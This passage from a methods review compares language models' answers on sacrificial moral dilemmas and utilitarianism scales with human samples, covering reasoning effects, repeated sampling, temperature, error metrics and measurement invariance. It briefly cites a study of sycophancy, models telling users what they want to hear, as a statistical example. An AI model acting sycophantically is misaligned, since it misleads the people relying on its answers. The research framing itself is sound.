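The choice of human sample matters mainly for impartial beneficence. The human averages in the table come from 282 participants, most of them college-educated. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, which covers 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries, reports averages of 3.88 for impartial beneficence and 3.38 for instrumental harm. Across these two samples and the French one, the averages range from 3.65 to 4.10 for impartial beneficence, but only from 3.19 to 3.38 for instrumental harm. Llama 3 70B's score of 4.01 for impartial beneficence is above the human average in the table but below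 the French one, while most of the models' scores for instrumental harm are well below all three human averages.

All these models answered alone. In the group experiments by Keshmirian and colleagues, discussion moved the two subscales in opposite directions.

GPT-4 scored low for instrumental harm but intervened in 79% of its replies to the dilemmas of Engel and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the questions on instrumental harm are about harming or torturing innocent people as a means, while many of the dilemmas involve diverting a trolley. Consistent with this, GPT-4 rarely chose to push the man off the footbridge, where his death is the means of saving the others. But its answers to the transplant dilemma don't fit this explanation unless the added sentence about the lever accounts for them.

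### Reasons before the choice and reasons after it

A model's explanation of a moral choice can change when the model has to give it before choosing instead of afterward, so it may not be a better guide to the model's moral outlook than the choice itself. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* with 640 scenarios about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (based on outcomes), such as "save the greater number", and eight deontological, such as "all lives are equal".

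The team measured the balance of reasons by subtracting the share that were deontological from the share that were consequentialist. When groups differed in size, they also measured what share of the extra lives the model chose to save. A model that chose at random would save 50%.

| Order | Balance of reasons | Consequentialist share | Extra lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then choice | 0.05 | 53% | 79% |
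| Choice, then reasons | 0.23 | 62% | 64% |

*The consequentialist share is calculated from the balance.*

Models that gave their reasons before choosing gave more deontological reasons, but they chose the larger group more often. Thinking first therefore made them look less utilitarian in their reasons but more utilitarian in their choices.

Part of the explanation is that a deontological reason can support saving more people. Across the models, appeals to the equal value of all lives went together with saving the larger group. A respondent who thinks that a doctor's life is worth no more than a criminal's has little left to consider except the number of lives. The team also chose which of the 16 labels to count as deontological. Protecting the vulnerable is one of them, for example, but a utilitarian could also have good reasons to do it.

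Samway and colleagues suggest that models that choose before giving reasons may rely on associations with the victims' age, sex or status and then justify the choice. Consistent with this, the reasons models gave before choosing were more closely related to their choices than the reasons they gave afterward, though this does not prove that the earlier reasons caused the choices.

Before the choice, models gave consequentialist and deontological reasons almost equally often on average, with consequentialist ones slightly ahead (a balance of 0.05). Samway and colleagues write that this reasoning tends to favor deontological principles, which is true in comparison with the later explanations. Models gave mostly consequentialist reasons before choosing when the victims differed in age (0.36) and mostly deontological ones when they differed in gender (−0.14).

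### Whether stronger reasoning makes models more utilitarian

Pfeffer and colleagues ask whether smarter models make more utilitarian judgments because numbers of lives are easier to work with than rights. They took the idea partly from Greene's theory that deliberation leads people toward utilitarian judgments, while emotion leads them toward deontological ones. They compared only two models, which may also have differed in training data and safety restrictions.

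In March 2026, Himmelreich tested the idea on two OpenAI models that answer directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and two that reason first, o3-mini and o3. One variant of the original prompt listed "No" before "Yes", another described the dilemma instead of only naming it, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the share of "yes" answers in 100 replies per prompt.

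| Dilemma and model | Original | "No" listed first | Described | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Switch, GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
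| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

In the switch case, the apparent effect of reasoning disappears. Even without reasoning first, GPT-4o mini accepted pulling the lever every time it was given the original prompt. GPT-4o seemed reluctant because 69% of its replies were refusals or evasions, but it almost always said yes when the prompt instead described the dilemma or asked whether pulling the lever was permissible. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice ("Should I...?"). That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that described the dilemma changed only the opening sentence and kept the same question.

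The footbridge case gives the idea some support. When the prompt described the dilemma, the two reasoning models endorsed the push in 71% and 43% of replies, while the other two never did. But with the original prompt, OpenAI's later reasoning models endorsed the push less often than the older o1-mini. "Yes" made up 2 of o3-mini's 14 clear answers (14%) and 5 of o3's 45 (11%), compared with 67% of o1-mini's.

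GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering, had the highest rate for the footbridge case, at 92%. It may have treated "permissible" as a weaker claim than "should", as people can. It may also have been biased toward "yes", since it kept answering "yes" to the switch case even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

In the dilemmas of Engel and colleagues, GPT-4 intervened more often than GPT-3.5, but more than half of the gap comes from how the team counted refusals. They treated each refusal to decide as a decision not to intervene, and GPT-3.5 refused often. The intervention rates were 54% for GPT-3.5, 79% for GPT-4 and 76% for o3-mini with refusals included, and 70%, 82% and 76% without them. The newer reasoning model, o3-mini, intervened less often than GPT-4 either way. In the transplant dilemma, o3-mini left the healthy patient alone in 72% of replies, while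 GPT-4 almost always chose the operation.

The broadest evidence that reasoning models are more utilitarian comes from Samway and colleagues, who paired six of them with similar ordinary models. The reasoning model saved a larger share of the extra lives in every pair, by 2 to 29 percentage points, and gave more consequentialist reasons in five of the six. The ordinary models also had to think step by step before choosing, so the difference seems to come from how the reasoning models were trained, not merely from thinking step by step.

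It is less clear that the reasoning models were more willing to do harm, because forced choices between crash victims do not test this. The increase may also reflect more consistent answers. Llama 3.1 8B saved 58% of the extra lives, not far from the 50% expected from guessing, while its reasoning counterpart saved 87%. DeepSeek V3 already saved 94%, and its reasoning counterpart saved 96%. If reasoning mainly removes random or irrelevant influences, it should have the largest effect on models whose answers were erratic without it.

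Samway and colleagues found no reliable overall relationship between models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and whether their reasons were consequentialist or deontological. More capable models did, though, give more consequentialist reasons when one group of people was larger and more deontological ones when the groups were equal. Someone who counts lives when the numbers differ and otherwise refuses to rank people would answer the same way. In the Greatest Good Benchmark, larger models tended to agree less with impartial beneficence, so the more capable models were less utilitarian on that subscale.

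The cleanest test of how reasoning affects a model's moral judgments is to switch it on and off in the same model. Madur compared five models this way and found few changed verdicts and no common shift toward utilitarianism in the moral theories the models named. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.1 named utilitarianism somewhat more often, GPT-5.5 named both utilitarianism and deontology more often and other theories less often, and the other three models barely changed. No shift exceeded 5 percentage points. Only 15 of the 100 scenarios were trolley problems or similar dilemmas, so reasoning could still have a larger effect on judgments about sacrifice.

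The differences between developers' models were larger than the effect of reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash labeled about 59% of its answers utilitarian at either reasoning setting, more than any other model, while GPT-5.5 labeled the most answers deontological, between 41% and 45%.

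## Repeated model answers compared with many human respondents

Suppose that 60 of 100 people accept a sacrifice and that one model accepts it in 60 of 100 runs. The usual formula gives both results the same 95% interval, from about 50% to 69%. The human interval estimates what share of a population would accept the sacrifice, while the model's interval estimates how likely that model is to accept it on another run with the same prompt and settings.

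Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a dilemma, and a model answers yes in 60 of 100 runs. The people disagree with one another, and most of them might well give the same answer again next week. The model's runs all come from a single program that draws its answers at random, so more runs only give a more precise estimate of its probability of answering yes to that prompt. After 10,000 runs the confidence interval would shrink to between 59% and 61%, but the researcher would know no more about other models or other wordings, which can change the result. In Himmelreich's tests, GPT-4o's acceptance of pulling the lever rose from 14% to 100% when the prompt described the dilemma instead of only naming it.

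Repeated runs of a model are a proper sample when the question is about that model's performance on one test. In 2023, *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* gave the Moral Competence Test, a questionnaire, to two versions of ChatGPT, 100 times in all. The average score was 29.0 for ChatGPT 4.0 and 19.3 for ChatGPT 3.5, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The study calls this score the C-index, which is unrelated to the *C* of the CNI model. The result shows that the two versions score differently on this questionnaire, but it contains only two dilemmas, so the result doesn't show that the newer version is more competent at moral problems in general.

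Repeated runs of a few models are a poor sample of language models as a group. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15 times each in April 2025 and treated the 60 trials like human participants. People find "tragic" choices, such as worker safety against environmental protection, harder than routine ones, such as higher pay against a shorter commute. Only 40% of the trials showed this pattern, and in 53% the model rated the routine choice at least as hard. But GPT-4o showed the human pattern in 87% of its trials and Claude in 7%. If Claude had been replaced by a second model that behaved like GPT-4o, the 40% would have been 60% and the 53% would have been 33%. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on which four models were chosen, and running the same models more times would not change that.

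### What ten repeats add

Repeating a scenario usually adds some information, but less than adding a new scenario does. Let *n* be the number of scenarios, *m* the number of times the model answers each one, and *r* the correlation between two answers to the same scenario. If *r* is 0, repeated answers are no more alike than answers to different scenarios, and if *r* is 1, they are always the same. The average of *m* answers to one scenario has a variance of [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / *m* times that of a single answer. The *nm* answers are therefore worth only this many independent ones:

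effective sample size = *nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The denominator is the "design effect" that Leslie Kish defined for survey samples. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies it to repeated model answers. The effective number of answers falls from *nm* when *r* = 0 to *n*, the number of scenarios, when *r* = 1. With 12 scenarios, ten repeats and *r* = 0.5, the 120 answers are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. More repeats cannot raise that number above *n*/*r*, which is 24 here.

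Even a low correlation between responses to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each prompt has many responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in 8,830 responses to 350 prompts from eight variants of Google's Gemini. The correlation within a prompt was 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample of about 1,716. Confidence intervals that treat every response as independent are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects kept their direction when the analysis accounted for the correlation.

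Wu and Deng asked each of their 48 dilemmas ten times, which gives 120 answers for each of the four versions. The ten answers to a dilemma seem nearly always to have been identical, so *r* is close to 1 and the 120 answers carry only about as much information as 12 independent ones. Among the rates for single agents, the only exception is Llama3-8B's 9.17%, or 11 of 120. If the model accepted the action in one dilemma all ten times and in another dilemma once, *r* is about 0.91 and the effective sample is about 13.

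The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, shows how much this matters. For an acceptance rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, it runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Qwen-1.5-14B accepted 5 of the 12 acts that a norm demanded and that did more good than harm. The Wilson interval for this rate is about 19% to 68%. Wu and Deng report an interval a quarter as wide, from 0.355 to 0.478 (with a stray minus sign before the lower figure). They give the same margin of 6.1 percentage points for all of Qwen's rates in this comparison, even those of 0%, where the interval extends to an impossible −6%. This margin is almost exactly what one gets by treating all the repeats as independent and averaging their variance over the four versions and both observer conditions.

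Wu and Deng draw conclusions about how the models respond to norms and consequences in general, and for that purpose their 12 scenarios are a small sample of those they could have used. If the study were meant to describe only these 12 scenarios, the rates would be nearly exact, because the model's answers hardly varied, and they would not need intervals or significance tests.

The human scores also depend on the choice of scenarios. The published intervals for *C*, *N* and *I* mostly extend 0.03 to 0.05 on either side, but everyone in those studies judged the same few scenarios. Dropping the ransom scenario alone raised *N* by as much as 0.09. A different set of scenarios could therefore change the human scores by more than their intervals suggest.

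### How repeats distort significance tests

Counting every answer ten times makes a difference look more reliable without changing its size. The standard error shrinks by a factor of √10, so a test statistic such as *z* becomes about 3.2 times as large. A false-positive rate of 5% would then rise to about 54%.

Wu and Deng's analysis of variance seems to have counted each repeated answer as an independent participant. Its error terms have 238 and 714 degrees of freedom, which fits 240 participants (12 scenarios × 10 repeats × 2 conditions). With one average per scenario in each condition, the error terms would have 11 and 33 degrees of freedom.

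Qwen's weaker response to norms under observation, for example, comes from only four of 24 dilemmas. Suppose four answers changed from yes to no and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would go the same way 12.5% of the time (*p* = .125), so the evidence is weak. If each of these changes were counted ten times, all 40 would go the same way, and *p* would fall to about two in a trillion.

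Qwen's overall response to norms is still statistically significant when each scenario is counted only once. Qwen accepted a demanded act in at least seven of the 12 scenarios and never accepted a forbidden one. Seven differences in the same direction give *p* = .016.

### Analyzing scenarios instead of replies

The simplest remedy is to average the repeats first, so that each scenario contributes one score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a more general correction, clustered standard errors. For each pair of answers in the same group, it multiplies their deviations from the mean and adds the product to the usual variance. If the answers in a group always agree, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the correction disappears.

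Another remedy is to resample whole scenarios, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. A program draws 12 scenarios at random from the original 12, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the answers to each scenario it draws. It recalculates the result, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. For the CNI dilemmas, it should keep the four versions of a scenario together, because they share a story and any ambiguity in it.

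Mixed-effects models can handle several sources of variation at once. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends one with separate terms for scenarios and for sessions, meaning independently started runs of the model. For yes-or-no answers, it can take the form

logit *P*(yes) = β₀ + β₁ × condition + *u*(scenario) + *v*(session)

where logit *P* is the logarithm of the odds, *u* measures how far a scenario raises or lowers acceptance, and *v* does the same for a session. The workflow warns that correlation among runs reflects randomness in a model's replies to a prompt, so researchers should not interpret it as they would differences among people.

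These models can fail without an obvious sign. In a first attempt at a simulation, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fitted one to weakly clustered yes-or-no data. The program estimated the variation between clusters as zero, so the result matched that of an ordinary analysis that ignores clustering. Researchers should therefore check the estimated variances before relying on the *p* values.

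No method can make 12 scenarios as informative as 100. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, because the errors tend to be too small with fewer. When the claim is about models in general, each model is a cluster. With panels of 11 to 20 models, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Even Sauter and Schirmer's 22 models fall well short of 50, and many of them come from the same few developers.

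Detecting a smaller difference takes more scenarios. Estimating an acceptance rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 scenarios, eight times as many as the extended CNI set has for each version. In one of Miller's examples, it takes about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models.

Wording each scenario in several ways helps to separate a moral preference from a habit of answering, but it doesn't create new scenarios. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the replies to them, which reduces 195 rows of data to 75 independent units in one of its measurements. A dilemma study that uses six forms of each question can group its answers in the same way and report separately how much they vary between forms.

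### Temperature as a substitute for human variety

Researchers who want repeated runs of a model to represent different people can raise the temperature until the answers vary as much as people's do. Westover (2026), in *The Context Sensitivity Paradox*, compared 300 managers and executives with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on workplace dilemmas, such as whether to lay off employees. The table shows the preprint's measure of total variation in the recommendations and the share of model replies that were coherent.

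| Respondents | Variation | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Models at temperature 0.3 | 0.26 | 99.6% |
| Models at temperature 0.5 | 0.36 | 98.8% |
| Models at temperature 0.7 | 0.41 | 97.2% |
| Models at temperature 1.0 | 0.49 | 91.6% |
| People | 0.42 | not reported |

The main analysis uses a temperature of 0.7, which Westover chose after seeing that it matched human variation. At 0.3 the models would have seemed more uniform than people, and at 1.0 more varied. Westover acknowledges that this is circular and describes the match as a result of calibration, not a finding about models. The preprint also gives a GPT-4 version date later than the tests, so its figures are best read as an illustration of how the choice of temperature affects the comparison.

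Matching the total variation does not mean matching people on each dilemma. Suppose that a model answers yes 95% of the time to each of two dilemmas at a temperature of 1, while 90% of people answer yes to one and 60% to the other. By the formula for temperature, the model would match people on the first dilemma at about 1.3 and on the second at about 7.3. No single setting works for both. If most people answer no to a third dilemma and the model leans toward yes, no temperature can produce a match, because raising it only moves the probability of a yes toward 50%. (This reasoning applies exactly only when the answer is a single token. A model that reasons first can reach a different conclusion at a higher temperature.)

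Some preferences are so strong that a high temperature hardly affects them. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two patients in 14 cases. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o made the same choice in all ten runs for 12 of the cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced gibberish at that temperature.

In two cases in that test, GPT-4o always chose one patient at temperatures of 0 and 2 and always chose the other at 1, and several other models showed the same reversal. Temperature alone is very unlikely to explain this, so the runs probably differed in some other way, such as the order of the patients. The test is therefore better evidence of how consistent the answers were than of which patient the models preferred.

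### How much model answers vary

Dickerson and colleagues ran each model 60 times at the default temperature of 1 and compared its choices with those of people in an earlier study. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. The models departed from their own usual choice in 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of their answers.

Some of this gap comes from comparing one respondent with many. A person who answered the same 14 questions 60 times would probably also vary less than a crowd does. The gap is a defect only if the runs are supposed to represent a population. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that many people put their questions to the same model. That matters because, if a hospital or a large group of users relies on one model, a view that a sixth of people hold may almost never appear in its recommendations.

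A model can also give the same answer every time without taking a side, for example by always recommending a coin flip. Most models in the 2025 study rarely chose a coin flip when it was an option, but in the later kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, deciding at random was the models' most common answer.

Newer models are also less varied than people. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three open models on 450 everyday norm violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear. They asked the models and 871 people how the violator and any observers would feel and react. Entropy measures how widely answers spread over the possible responses:

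*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers that choose response *k*. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 98–2 split 0.14 bits. All six models had reliably lower entropy than people. People used the whole range of emotional intensity fairly evenly, while the models' ratings clustered around the middle.

Models' answers vary less than people's, and this matters most where people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) finds that models' judgments of real dilemmas closely match people's when people largely agree, but not when they are divided. An average would hide this difference if people largely agreed on most of the dilemmas. Prompting the models to consider a wider range of values substantially reduced the gap between their judgments and people's.

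#### Whether personas restore the variety

Another way to increase variety is to tell the model to answer as different people. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 16,000 participants in a 32-country survey on family values. The model then predicted each person's answers.

The personas produced a more realistic spread of answers than repeating the same question 500 times, but they predicted individuals' answers poorly. Predicted and actual answers correlated at .28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Personas also don't always create variety. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, ERNIE 4.0's norm scores were nearly constant even with personas.

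Asking the model how people's answers would be distributed usually worked better than using personas. Dillion, Liu and colleagues asked the model for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, or for the average and standard deviation of the answers. The best of these methods matched the survey more closely than personas did in 30 of the 32 countries, on a measure that accounts for how far apart the answers are.

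Repeated sampling was again among the weakest methods when the team tested it on 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated. The team collected 500 replies per scenario at a temperature of 1. The best alternative depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it gave the percentages itself, but Qwen3 32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

These methods improve simulations of people, but not comparisons with them. A model may correctly predict that people split 60–40 on the footbridge dilemma and still give the same answer every time it is asked for its own judgment. A study of whether models are more utilitarian than people therefore can't use the prediction in place of the model's own answers.

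### Correlation, error and distance

Researchers also have to decide what counts as agreement between a model and people. Many studies report a correlation, which measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall with people's, but not whether the two sets of ratings differ in level or scale. The table gives invented ratings of four acts on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

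| Act | People's average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lost wallet | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Cutting in line | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Giving up a seat on the bus | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| *Correlation with people* | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| *Mean absolute error* | | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| *Mean squared error* | | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Model A has a perfect correlation with people although every one of its ratings is wrong. Model B puts some of the acts in the wrong order, yet its ratings are closer on average. With *mᵢ* for the model's rating of item *i*, *hᵢ* for people's average and *k* for the number of items, the two error measures are:

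- mean absolute error = (1/*k*) Σ |*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*|
- mean squared error = (1/*k*) Σ (*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)²

Squaring gives large errors more weight. If the researcher averages the signed errors instead, Model A's average error is zero, because its overly harsh judgments of bad acts and overly generous judgments of good ones cancel out. A test for overall bias would therefore not detect these errors.

A wide range of items also makes a high correlation more likely. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and are unrelated to people's ratings. If the items range from murder to heroic rescue and people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, the correlation is 2.5 / √(2.5² + 0.8²), or about .95. If the items are all hard dilemmas and the averages have a standard deviation of only 0.8, the same errors give a correlation of about .71. A high correlation on varied acts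 is therefore weak evidence of agreement on sacrificial dilemmas.

For yes-or-no questions, studies often count how many times a model agrees with the majority of people, which ignores the size of that majority. If 60% of people accept a sacrifice, a model that always accepts it agrees with the majority, while a model that accepts it 45% of the time does not. But the second model's acceptance rate is only 15 percentage points from the human rate, while the first model's is 40 points away.

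Models can also agree with the majority of people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the majority of human annotators on 88% or 89% of moral judgments. The annotators and models also chose the principles that supported their judgments. For questions about duties, the overlap between the human and model choices was only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1.

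To compare the whole spread of answers, researchers can use the total variation distance. If *p*ₖ is the share of people who choose answer *k* and *q*ₖ is the model's share, it is

total variation distance = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

A total variation distance of 0.40 means that 40% of the answers would have to change to make the distributions identical. The earth mover's distance also accounts for how far each answer has to move along the scale, unlike the total variation distance and the related Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose that half of people rate an act −1 and half rate it 1, while a model always rates it 0. The averages match, but the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because no answers overlap. The earth mover's distance is also 1, because answers have to move one point on average. If people were split between −4 and 4, the total variation distance would stay at 1, but the earth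 mover's distance would rise to 4.

### From a correlation of .95 to gaps in 52 of 60 situations

An early study, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), compared moral ratings from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, with people's average ratings of 464 scenarios, ranging from stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. After the model received 16 further scenarios as examples, its ratings correlated with people's at .95.

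The team called this an anecdote and noted that any one model "can act as only a single participant". They also found exceptions in cases where intuitions conflict. Unlike people, the model did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that moral psychology still needs human subjects.

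According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues (2025) examined the size of the errors by comparing text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings again correlated highly with people's, but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. Like Model A, the models tended to rate bad acts as worse and good acts as better than people did. They also rated neutral acts more favorably than people did.

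One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an average of many ratings can take far more values than a single rating. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people judged very differently, which averaging doesn't explain. A correlation across all 60 situations can hide these errors because most of it comes from the large gap between good and bad acts.

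More recent models make smaller errors. On the 144 scenarios from 2026, the correlations ranged from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. The mean squared error was 1.92 for GPT-3.5, 1.37 for GPT-4o mini, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-5's were, despite GPT-5's higher correlation, with a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 0.75 points on the nine-point scale, compared with about 1 point for GPT-5.

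People's averages contain error too. When Dillion, Liu and colleagues repeatedly split their human sample into random halves, the halves' averages differed by 0.23 points in a typical scenario. The difference was statistically significant every time, even though both halves came from the same population. A statistically significant difference between a model and people is therefore not necessarily meaningful. The models' typical errors are still several times as large as 0.23 points, even allowing for the slightly different measure.

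Human averages are even less reliable when the scenarios are confusing. Schröder and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that models matched people much less closely on the new versions, one of which described a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". Dillion, Liu and colleagues asked people how confusing the scenarios were. Rewording raised the models' average error by 1.08 points, but adjusting for confusion reduced this increase to 0.63. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the lack of significance doesn't show that the remaining increase was due to chance. People may also disagree about a scenario because it is morally difficult.

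### What a comparison has to report

A study should report the number of models, scenarios, wordings and repeats separately, not just the total number of replies, along with the correlation between repeats, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends. For Qwen, a full report would state that the model accepted 5 of 12 acts, that its ten answers to each dilemma were identical at temperature zero, and that the 95% interval for its acceptance rate across scenarios runs from 19% to 68%. Researchers should choose a temperature that suits the purpose of the study, and either fix it before they see the human results or report results at several settings.

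Readers need to know who the human respondents were, how many judged each scenario and how their answers were distributed. An average of 4 on a seven-point scale can mean that most respondents were indifferent or that they split into two opposed groups, and a model that always answers 4 resembles them only in the first case.

Researchers should report the average error alongside any correlation. The same error, calculated between two random halves of the human sample, shows how close a model could reasonably come. For claims that models are more utilitarian than people, the direction of each difference also matters, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If researchers also publish the individual replies, others can repeat the analysis by scenario, which the twelfths in Wu and Deng's tables made partly possible.

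## Whether the same score means the same thing for people and models

Even when a comparison uses enough scenarios, suitable statistics and a well-described human sample, the same score may measure different things in people and models. If a model and a group of people both have an *N* of 0.5, for example, that alone does not show that the dilemmas measured the same thing in both.

### What a shared scale requires

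Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. Each item of a test must relate to the trait in the same way in every group that takes it. For a questionnaire, the usual equation for the answer to item *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *τ*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

where *ξ* is the respondent's level of the trait, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on it, *τ*ᵢ is the answer to expect when *ξ* is zero, and *ε*ᵢ is noise. If *λ* and *τ* are the same in two groups, their average scores are comparable. If only *λ* is the same, researchers can still study what goes along with higher scores within each group, but a gap between the averages may come from *τ*.

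One statement on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is about sacrificing a leg to save a life. A model has no leg to lose, so it may agree more readily than an equally impartial person would. If this raises its rating of the statement by one point, its average across the five impartial beneficence statements rises by 0.2. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers cannot treat a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's until they have tested for invariance, meaning whether the test measures the same thing in the same way for both.

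Tests with personality questionnaires suggest that the same score may not mean the same thing for people and models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes how Dorner and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to three models in 2023. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people.

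*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026), the largest study of this problem, compared 56 chat models with 20,993 people. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool", so the average ratings for the two kinds of statement should correlate negatively across respondents. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among people but +.68 among models. Under the paper's equations, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from a bias toward one end of the scale is (1 + *ρ*) / 2, where *ρ* is this correlation. That gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. The bias was weaker in proprietary models than in open ones, but still present.

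These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's score is bias. If models hardly differ in a trait, even a moderate bias will account for most of the variation in their scores. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and attitudes to risk, so the percentages may not hold for moral dilemmas.

Their remedy, which does carry over, is to use tests in which the trait calls for "yes" on half of the items and "no" on the other half, so that a bias toward one answer cancels out. The CNI dilemmas are balanced in this way for *C* and *N* but not for *I*. A habit of answering "no" inflates *I*, so it is the least likely of the three to mean the same thing for people and models. The Oxford scale is not balanced at all, because agreeing with any of its nine statements counts as utilitarian. But a general tendency to agree would raise scores on both subscales,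 so it cannot by itself explain why many chat models endorsed impartial beneficence while rejecting instrumental harm.

### How to test the CNI scores

A test of invariance for the CNI scores would first check whether the equations fit the models' answers as well as they fit people's. A good fit would be only weak evidence of invariance, because the equations leave a single prediction to test.

Checking each scenario separately would reveal more. In each one, a model should be more willing to accept the act when a norm demands it and when the benefits are greater. The scenarios with the largest effects in people should also have the largest effects in models. This kind of check revealed the problem with the ransom scenario in human data. A model might fail on different scenarios, in which case removing the ransom scenario would not make its scores comparable with people's.

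People's *C* and *N* scores barely change over a month. The stability of models' scores needs a different test, because a model given the same dilemmas again at temperature zero mostly repeats its answers. Researchers could score many models on half of the scenarios and check whether those scores predict the models' scores on the other half.

If a score means the same thing for people and models, it should also correlate with other measures in the same way for both. When Gawronski and Ng pooled six human studies, people who were more accepting of instrumental harm on the Oxford scale had a clearly lower *N* (a correlation of −.44) but not a reliably higher *C*. Impartial beneficence was not reliably related to *C* either. If a large set of models showed different correlations, the scores would probably mean something different for models.

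None of the CNI studies of models discussed so far appears to report such a set of tests. Wu and Deng did not even report the fit of the CNI equations, and Keshmirian and colleagues compared ratings by regression, which does not test those equations.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's choices fit any ranking of moral principles. They showed GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok families pairs of short texts, each describing a violation of one of seven principles, and asked which violation was worse. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking can describe its choices. Each model received six sets of descriptions in two presentation orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models.

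The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, and in 10 of GPT-5.2's 12. But reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the results, four of the five models showed a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, similar to the one most people gave in an earlier study. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

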